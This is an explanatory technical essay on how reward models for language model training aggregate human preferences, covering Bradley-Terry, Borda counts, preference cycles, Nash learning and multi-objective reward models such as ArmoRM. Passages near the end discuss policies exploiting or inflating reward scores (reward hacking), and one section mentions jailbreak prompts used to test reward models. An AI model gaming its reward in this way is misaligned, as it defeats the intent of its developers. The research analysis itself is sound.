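*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes annotators who each add a personal bias to each answer's true value and pick the answer with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices of randomly selected annotators obey the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. If it follows a normal distribution, they obey the older Thurstone model, which has a very similar curve. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than the assumption that everyone's bias varies around the same values.

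The second assumption is testable because it implies that odds multiply along a chain of answers. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the odds are 2.33 and 4, so the odds for A over C must be 9.33, a probability of 90%. If people prefer A to C only 75% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures.

Because of this restriction, the model needs little data. Fang and colleagues point out that n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model describes them with n − 1 free parameters. For ten answers, that is 9 parameters for 45 pairs.

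### Cycles

Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers. One group ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the last C > A > B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each answer gets a single score, the scores can match at most two of these majorities.

The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true two-thirds probability, so the problem is hard to detect from the loss. In a small sample, the highest-scoring answer would be determined by chance, and a policy trained on the scores would learn to favour that answer.

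Most preference data can't show how common cycles are. Finding one takes at least three answers to the same prompt and a label for every pair, but many datasets have only two answers per prompt. Labellers who rank several answers, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, can't express a cycle because a ranking puts the answers in a single order.

Some studies have measured cycles in the choices of language models. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 models to judge answers from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The 8-billion-parameter model had an intransitivity rate of 10.8% overall and 8.5% for instruction following. If these rates are the share of three-answer sets that contain a cycle, a judge that chose at random within each pair would have a rate of 25%.

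Cycles also seem to become rarer as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle, across 20 models choosing between items from Quora. Models that strongly favour one position in the prompt are more likely to produce cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be due to chance with only 14 models left. At least some measured cycles therefore come from faulty judging.

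Other cycles come from pooling samples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model can follow one consistent order in some samples and a different one in others, so cycles appear only in the combined choices. None of these studies measured people choosing between chatbot answers, so they don't show how much a single score loses on human data.

### Mixed groups and the Borda count

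When groups of people have different preferences, a Bradley-Terry reward model can give the higher score to the answer people value less on average, even when there are only two answers. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the time, and the model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But the mean value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B, because the majority values B only 0.1 less than A, while the minority values it 1 more.

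Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They give the example of a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices would remove information that poorer students need from the chatbot's answers.

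Their main theorem identifies how the Bradley-Terry model combines such groups. It ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule, which here is an answer's average chance of being preferred:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The reason is visible in the loss. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly must leave the loss unchanged. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, this requires

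Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The left side rises with r(a), so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score.

Adding another answer can therefore reverse the order of two existing ones. In the next example, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A (%) | Preferred to B (%) | Preferred to C (%) | Average (%) | Bradley-Terry score |
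|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, so there is no cycle. Yet the Bradley-Terry model scores B highest and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to A. If the data contained no comparisons with C, A would score higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

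The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of mean values under certain conditions, mainly that people's deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The 60–40 example violates this condition because opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B.

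The Borda count also limits the influence of strong feelings, because it depends on how each person ranks an answer among the alternatives, not on how much they value it. This limit is harmful in the Pell Grant example, but it can stop a small group with extreme views from dominating the result.

Replacing the Bradley-Terry rule wouldn't recover the mean values. If the 60% valued B at 0 instead of 0.9, they would make the same choices, but the means would be 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone. Developers would need more information, such as how strongly people feel or which group they belong to.

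The Borda theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that each answer's score can vary freely. A neural network shares its weights across prompts and answers, so real reward models may only approximate the Borda order.

### Labels that mix two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how hidden context affects reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Annotators judged some pairs in this dataset by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the criterion as an input. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

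They also trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version uses a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. To choose cautiously, they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that might be bad by either criterion.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
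|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Fixed set of scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |

Both versions that predict a distribution preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did, until the researchers scored answers by the 1st percentile of that distribution. The researchers compared rankings of fixed answers and did not train policies with these reward models.

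The distributions did help detect the mixture. In the normal version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that the labels follow more than one criterion.

### Near-certain preferences

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. The loss is 0.127 when the scores differ by 2, 0.0067 when they differ by 5, and 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores for this reason.

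The problem can also occur when people disagree about a pair, because a single label can't distinguish a 60% preference from a unanimous one. Limited training and similar pairs with opposite labels can keep the scores from growing too far, but neither is part of the Bradley-Terry model.

Large gaps are also hard to estimate. Raising the probability from 50% to 50.5% changes the gap by 0.02, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

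An inflated reward gap weakens the KL penalty during policy training. At β = 1, the exact solution to the usual objective multiplies the odds of the better answer by 148 for a gap of 5 and by about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found DPO, which also relies on the Bradley-Terry rule, can overfit when preferences are deterministic.

### The defence from order consistency

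Sun and colleagues give two arguments for Bradley-Terry reward models. The first is that these models can be fitted to sparse data. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, which is plenty to estimate a score for each, but a reward model's training set may compare each answer only once. The network can still estimate scores because it learns to predict them from features that many answers share. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted score differences approach the true ones as data grow, provided that true scores exist, vary smoothly with the features, and rarely imply near-certain preferences.

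Their other argument is that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. It needs only to put answers in the right order, which they call order consistency. They assume that annotators pick the truly better answer more reliably when the difference in value is larger. If the reward model agrees with the annotators' labels with probability at least 1 − δε, it then agrees with the true order with probability at least

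1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers that can be chosen within limits (ε must be below 0.15). The share of pairs on which annotators fall short of a required reliability, about 97% at ε = 0.05, is at most κ.

The theorem guarantees little at realistic levels of agreement. With ε = δ = 0.05, the reward model must match 99.75% of the labels, and the theorem then guarantees an accuracy of 75% minus κ. Even with the most favourable choice of ε and δ, the guarantee exceeds 50% only if agreement with the labels exceeds about 98.4%, but reward models typically match individual human labels about two thirds of the time. The theorem still supports the general idea that learning to predict reliable labels also means learning the true order.

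An ordinary classifier can also learn that order. Sun and colleagues propose training one to predict whether an answer won without seeing the answer it was compared with. The score is the logarithm of the predicted odds. If opponents are chosen at random, the classifier estimates an answer's average chance of winning, which is again its Borda count, so it would also rank A first in the 60–40 example.

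### What 12,000 runs tested

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including fine-tuned versions, and prompts from the two parts of HH-RLHF. Gold reward models served as annotators. The trained reward models were small neural networks or, for the classifier only, decision trees, and they scored answers using numerical summaries of the text. The researchers then measured how much each trained model increased the gold reward under best-of-500 sampling.

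The classifiers generally gained more, and their advantage grew with the share of wrong labels, which ranged from about 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry models did better when less than 10% of the labels were wrong. At one fixed noise level, the classifiers also did better with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs.

These experiments can't show how either method handles cycles or mixed groups, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry rule with a single set of values. They chose the better answer with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference in gold reward. The Bradley-Terry model still often did worse than the other method, so a correct assumption about the annotators doesn't guarantee the best results from noisy labels.

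In another experiment, annotators compared answers to different prompts. This improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons could also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which ordinary preference pairs can't do. A gold model can compare any two scores, but a person may find it hard to say whether a good summary is better than good travel advice.

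### Is the right order enough for policy-gradient training?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the defence works well there. Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-N, partly because running PPO for each set-up would have taken too much compute.

Policy-gradient training depends on the average score, so two reward models that rank answers in the same order can still rank policies differently. Suppose both models score a poor answer 0 and the best answer 1, but the first scores a middling answer 0.6 and the second scores it 0.3. A policy that gives the best and the poor answer equally often averages 0.5 under both models. A policy that always gives the middling answer does better than that under the first model and worse under the second.

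Without a KL penalty, training for long enough could lead to the best answer in both cases, but with the penalty, the ideal policy depends on the middling answer's score. If the three answers start out equally likely and β = 0.5, the ideal policy gives the middling answer 28% of the time when it scores 0.6 and 18% when it scores 0.3. Ranking the answers correctly also doesn't ensure fast training, as Razin and colleagues found with their low-variance reward model.

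Bradley-Terry gaps may not be the right ones, because they reflect how many people prefer an answer rather than how much they prefer it. An answer that everyone finds slightly better can get a huge gap, while one that 60% of people find far better gets a gap of only 0.41.

### General preference models

One alternative replaces each answer's score with a vector. In the general preference model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, the simplest version gives each answer two coordinates. The preference score for answer A over answer B is

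s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns it into a probability. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the verdict doesn't depend on which answer comes first.

Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with 70% probability. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula becomes r(A) − r(B), the score difference used in the Bradley-Terry model. Longer vectors combine several such pairs of coordinates and can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 passes through the network, whereas a model that reads two answers together needs 120 to cover every pair.

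The vectors can be learned from ordinary preference pairs. To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues reward each answer with its average preference score against other answers from the current policy. In a perfect cycle of equally common answers, every average is zero, so training favours none of them.

One study built four test sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A general preference model scored 100% on all four, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, so most of the Bradley-Terry results were close to the limit. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the result shows that the general preference model can represent cyclic preferences, but not how often that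 ability is useful.

On the first RewardBench, the best general preference model with a 2-billion-parameter base scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for the Bradley-Terry version. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because each RewardBench item has just two answers and a cycle needs at least three.

Results with trained policies are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with two methods, SPPO and their own GPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also reports a length-adjusted win rate. The table shows results after the last round, with the Bradley-Terry figure first and the general preference model's second.

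| Reward model size and training method | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Increase in answer length over Bradley-Terry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 / 45.6 | 40.0 / 36.1 | 17 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 / 48.3 | 42.2 / 37.7 | 20 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 / 41.6 | 42.6 / 39.5 | 22 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 / 41.5 | 40.4 / 39.0 | 65 |

The general preference model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 combinations of size, method and round, but the lower length-adjusted rate in 10 of them, so longer answers could account for much of its apparent advantage. A later paper, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), develops the approach by separating the cyclic part of people's preferences from the part that a single score can represent.

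### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace scores for individual answers with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. Developers can prompt a language model to pick the better answer, then fine-tune it on human choices. This model makes no Bradley-Terry assumption, but Zhang and colleagues point out that models of this kind can give a different preference when the two answers swap places.

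The aim is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the term "von Neumann winner".

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the policy with the higher average score can be the one people prefer less often. Suppose one policy's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 in 40% of cases and −3 in the other 60%. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.2, but people would prefer its answer only 43% of the time.

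Munos and colleagues illustrate a preference cycle with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of answers and picks at random on the other pairs. Suppose 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a slightly higher score than B or C. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy would always answer A, although people choose B over A 65% of the time. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. If the first group grew to just over a third of people, the Bradley-Terry policy would switch entirely to B, while the Nash policy would hardly change.

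A KL penalty makes the contrast less extreme. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.05, the Bradley-Terry policy would give A about 56% of the time, C 29% and B 15%. The Nash policy varies its answers, but that doesn't ensure each user gets the one they prefer, because it has no information about which group a user belongs to.

Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of mixed groups either. In the 60–40 example, A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always gives A, despite its lower mean value. In the example with three ranked answers, the Nash policy gives A, which the majority prefers, while the Bradley-Terry model chose B. But we can't tell from the choices whether A has the higher mean value.

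Munos and colleagues developed the Nash-MD algorithm to find the equilibrium. It samples one answer from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current and starting policies. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer beats the second, minus one half. Nash-MD uses this reward in a policy-gradient step with a KL penalty. For a policy with a separate probability for each answer and an exact preference model, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. At τ = 0.05, this bound takes about 3,200 steps to fall below 1.

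Munos and colleagues tried 12 variants on summarising Reddit posts and had the language model PaLM 2 Large compare the summaries. The best variant, which gave the starting policy a small weight in the mixture, won 59.8% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. Five of the 12 variants won more than half. A variant that always trained against the starting policy won 14.8%. The researchers say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, because the reward and preference models might differ in quality and they had not tuned every method.

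In PaLM 2's verdicts, the RLHF policy also beat one Nash variant, that variant beat a second, and the second beat the RLHF policy. Each winner was chosen only about 51% of the time, so random variation could have produced this cycle.

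## What does a multi-objective reward model add?

Multi-objective reward models give each answer several scores instead of one, whereas general preference models and Nash learning don't score answers individually. Developers of multi-objective models claim that people can interpret the scores, that anyone can adjust their weights, that a model learns more from ratings than from choices between answers, and that several scores are harder for a policy to exploit. Some also hope to capture preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent.

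### Learning from ratings

A multi-objective model usually learns from ratings of each answer instead of choices between answers. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and excluded about half of all annotations overall. Agreement on helpfulness (weighted kappa) rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.791 in the final data. Clearer guidelines account for part of the rise, but removing ratings that disagreed also raises agreement, so the final figure overstates how well people agree in general.

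To train the reward model, the team replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs five numbers, and minimised the squared error:

loss = Σ_k (score_k − rating_k)².

If an answer is rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, and the model predicts 2.5 and 4.2, the squared errors add 0.25 and 0.04 to the loss. Each answer has its own target, so scores for different prompts share a scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. The shared scale helps when developers filter answers to many prompts by a single threshold, but it matters less for RLOO and GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt.

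### From five scores to one ranking

Best-of-N and policy-gradient training both need a single number. Wang, Dong and colleagues used

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence,

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. Answer A covers every step but names the wrong washer, while answer B names the right one but skips a step. The last column swaps the weights for helpfulness and correctness.

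| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Original total | Total with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.075 | 6.225 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 6.225 | 6.075 |

Changing these two weights can reverse the order of A and B. A's total minus B's equals the weight on helpfulness minus the weight on correctness, so A scores higher whenever helpfulness has the larger weight.

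Pairs like this are unusual in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. Based on the published figures, the gap between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. In this example, the gap is a full point for each answer.

### How ArmoRM sets its weights

Fixed weights don't suit every prompt, because safety matters far more for a question about explosives than for an arithmetic problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced ArmoRM, which sets its weights according to the prompt.

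ArmoRM adds a linear layer to a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters that already had Bradley-Terry training. The layer predicts 19 ratings, such as honesty, code style and safety. The ratings come from eight datasets and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each training example has only some of the 19, so the loss skips the missing ones. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores because people rated helpfulness in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, under different guidelines.

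Most of these scores rise with verbosity. To correct for this, ArmoRM replaces each score r_i with

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity,

where the team chose λ_i so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.4, an answer with 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for verbosity drops to 0.38. A terser answer with 0.62 and 0.40 drops only to 0.46 and moves ahead. The correction removes an average relationship in one dataset. Verbosity may still raise scores on other kinds of prompt, and an answer that needs its length pays the same penalty as one that doesn't.

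A small gating network then reads the frozen model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) · r_i′(x, y),

where g_i(x) is the weight of quality i for prompt x. The team trained the gating network on ten collections of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM thus relies on Bradley-Terry training for both its underlying features and its weights, and on ratings only for the 19 scores in between.

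On the first RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Its Reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and its Chat Hard score from 65.1 to 76.8, while its Chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the design for the gain, but ArmoRM was also trained on more data, including about 80,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. They did not test the model without its gating network or its verbosity correction, so the source of the gain is unclear.

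### Readable scores and adjustable weights

A weighted sum splits exactly into its parts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a developer who finds that 60% of an answer's score comes from its length and removes that part. The breakdown shows how much each part contributes to the total, but not whether the score labelled "correctness" measures correctness. All 19 scores are linear functions of the same features, so a bias in those features can affect every score. The paper also doesn't test whether seeing the separate scores helps people predict or correct the model's verdicts.

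*reward-lens* (2026) traces how the score gap between two answers builds up from layer to layer inside a reward model. In a single-score Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whichever quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM, the gap reached that point earlier on average, and the point varied much more between pairs, which the paper attributes to the multi-objective design. But the two models were also trained on different data, and the layer at which a preference forms is weak evidence of whether its label is accurate.

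The case for adjustable weights is stronger because it follows from how the scores are combined. With best-of-N, a developer can change the weights and rerank stored answers immediately. A policy already trained with policy gradients needs another training run, unless it takes the desired qualities as input. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a policy that accepts a target rating for each quality, and got better answers when they requested 2 for both complexity and verbosity than when they requested 4. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many targets and tests how well models can follow each one.

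### Do more ratings make a more accurate reward model?

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is, so a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 yields the same label as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3. Wang, Dong and colleagues think keeping this information is one reason why their small dataset, HelpSteer2, did so well. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on the four main RewardBench categories after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1 after training on Open Assistant's data and 73.9 on HH-RLHF.

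Their own results suggest that the quality of the data mattered more than its format. The original HelpSteer dataset has ratings for the same five qualities, but only one person rated each answer, and a weaker model wrote the answers. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1 after training on it, lower than after training on either of the other two datasets.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* isolates the effect of the extra qualities by comparing two regression models. The one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and the one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The difference is too small to favour either model, but there is no sign that the other four ratings improved accuracy. They may have added little information, since the published correlations imply that the weighted sum of HelpSteer2 ratings has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the helpfulness rating alone.

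Ratings also miss some differences that appear when annotators choose between two answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Are several scores harder to exploit?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that a policy scored on several qualities has to improve on all of them, so it can't get a high total by exploiting one. A weighted sum doesn't enforce this, because a large gain on one quality can outweigh a loss on another. The policy may still inflate whichever score is easiest to raise, at the expense of the rest.

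Averaging scores cancels some of their errors if those errors differ. For five equally noisy scores whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is (1 + 4ρ)/5 of a single score's. That is 20% if the errors are independent but 84% if ρ is 0.8. Scores computed from the same features are probably closer to the second case.

To test the idea, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model and a multi-objective model from the same 2-billion-parameter base and combined their scores. They used prompts unlike those in the training data, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. With both PPO and best-of-N, the gold reward rose steadily under the combined score, which also beat two existing methods for preventing reward hacking. But with best-of-N, the Bradley-Terry model did better alone than in combination. The researchers attribute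 this to the multi-objective model being weak, since it had few ratings to learn from. They then trained both kinds of score in one network.

### A weighted sum is still one score

ArmoRM shares the Bradley-Terry model's difficulty with complicated preferences, including cycles, even though Wang, Xiong and colleagues cite that difficulty as part of their motivation for ArmoRM. Its weights depend only on the prompt, so each answer to a given prompt gets a single score, which rules out cycles. Two users who send the same prompt also get the same ranking of answers, even if their tastes differ.

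A reward model with a single output could, in principle, learn the same function as a multi-objective model that sums its scores, because both take the same prompt and answer as input. Separate scores may make that function easier to learn, but they don't let the model represent any more preferences. Replacing the sum with another formula, such as taking the lowest score, changes the ranking but still gives each answer a single number.

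The next example shows what it takes to go further.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, all three answers total 6. If the weights vary by user, someone who cares only about correctness gets A, someone who cares only about clarity gets B, and someone who cares only about brevity gets C. Varying the weights requires information about the user, which ArmoRM doesn't receive. Alternatively, a judge could ignore the totals and prefer whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, so comparing the separate scores without adding them up can produce a cycle.

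### Balanced answers that no weights select

A weighted sum can also overlook good compromises. An answer is on the Pareto front if no other available answer is at least as good on every quality and better on one. Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity, B scores 1 and 4, and C scores 2.4 on both. All three are on the front. If correctness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the totals are

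A: 1 + 3w, B: 4 − 3w, C: 2.4.

Whatever the weights, the higher of A's and B's scores is at least 2.5, so C never wins. If C scored 2.6 on both qualities, it would win for w between about 0.47 and 0.53.

Geometrically, choosing weights means moving a straight line towards the front and taking the first point it touches. This can't be a point where the front curves inwards. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that when the whole front curves inwards, only its two endpoints can be chosen. It also notes that a weighted sum can give very different answers the same score. At equal weights, A and B both total 2.5, although one is accurate and long-winded and the other is brief and often wrong.

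Under other formulas, the compromise can win. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) surveys several, including Tchebycheff scalarisation, which compares answers by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal and selects the one where it is smallest. If the ideal is 4 on both qualities and the weights are equal, A and B each fall short by 3 on one quality, while C's largest shortfall is 1.6, so C wins.

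This problem matters for best-of-N because the system returns one answer, but it is less clear how much it matters in policy training. A policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 2.5 on both qualities, which beats C on average, even though no user gets a balanced answer. The KL penalty also keeps the policy from dropping C entirely. With equal weights and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy gives C 29% of the time at β = 0.5 and 6% at β = 0.05.

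Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights limit how well policies perform. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using rewards computed by fixed rules. One of their methods increases the reward whenever training extends the Pareto front. It beat fixed weights on all three qualities in four of nine comparisons. But this method multiplies the whole reward by one factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes, and its gains can't come from reaching a non-convex part of the front.

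Their other method does change the weights during training, and they report that it produced better Pareto fronts than fixed weights did. This could be because the front has a non-convex region or because training was more efficient. Lu and colleagues found that some qualities are easier to learn than others, and with fixed weights, training continues to put effort into those that have stopped improving.

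### What the extra scores cost

Ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 10,700 pairs of answers, while Skywork trained its V2 models on 26 million preference pairs. Ratings from a language model are cheaper, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider them low-quality.

The five qualities in HelpSteer2 also differ in how reliably people rate them and in how much they add to helpfulness.

| Quality | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness |
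|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Apart from helpfulness, correctness is the only quality that annotators rated about as consistently, and its ratings largely duplicate those for helpfulness. Complexity and verbosity ratings add separate information, but people agree on them much less. When qualities are correlated, it is also hard to tell which one made an answer good, so a precise-looking breakdown of the total score can mislead.

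Someone must then choose the weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues picked those that best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench prompts, which ties the weights to that benchmark. ArmoRM learns its weights from preference pairs, so biases in those labels also affect the weights. The size of a weight can also be a misleading measure of an attribute's influence. The weight on coherence is more than half the weight on correctness, but coherence ratings vary so little that they change the total less than a third as much as correctness ratings do.

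A small change in a weight can have no effect or a large one. In the example with three answers on the front, any w below 0.5 selects B and any w above 0.5 selects A. *SURF* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights so that the resulting solutions spread evenly along the front. Another option is to map the whole front, but according to *One Model for All* (2026), existing algorithms for this require too much computation for language models with billions of parameters.

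### Letting annotators call two answers incomparable

Another approach infers several qualities from comparisons alone, without ratings. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the annotator give one of four verdicts: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Most preference data lack the last verdict. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators, for example, had to prefer one answer unless both were invalid.

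In the resulting multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, each option has a hidden value for each of d qualities. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options, S the sum of those differences and SD their standard deviation. Each verdict gets a score:

- First better: S/2
- Second better: −S/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ · √d · SD + β

The softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities. The constants α and β set how readily the annotator calls two options equal or incomparable, and γ sets the sensitivity to conflict between qualities. The table gives the probabilities for two qualities with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

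| Differences | First better (%) | Second better (%) | Equally good (%) | Incomparable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 66 | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| 0 and 0 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 17 |
| 3 and −3 | 8 | 8 | 21 | 64 |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that scored options by the sum of their qualities would predict 50% in both of the last two rows. The new model distinguishes a conflict between qualities from a lack of difference. But when the annotator picks one option, the odds depend only on S, so these choices still follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the model can't represent cyclic preferences.

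Drago and colleagues prove bounds on the error in the predicted verdicts, assuming that the hidden values are linear functions of known features and that verdicts follow the model. If training finds the best fit, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. But they also prove that with two or more qualities, no model that handles all four verdicts sensibly can have a convex loss, so training can stop at a worse fit. The bound then has an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable verdicts and doesn't shrink with more data.

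If the comparisons are varied enough, the verdicts always determine the sum of the qualities. With two qualities, they also determine the separate values, except for which quality is which and how strongly the two diverge. With three or more, infinitely many sets of values fit the verdicts equally well. A developer who wants a correctness score and a verbosity score therefore can't recover them from these comparisons alone.

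These limits carry over to the trained policy. The policy that is best for the learned sum is also best for the true sum. For two qualities, policies trained on weighted sums of the learned values are on the true Pareto front if both weights are positive. For three qualities, policies trained with very uneven weights are only approximately on the front. For more than three, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

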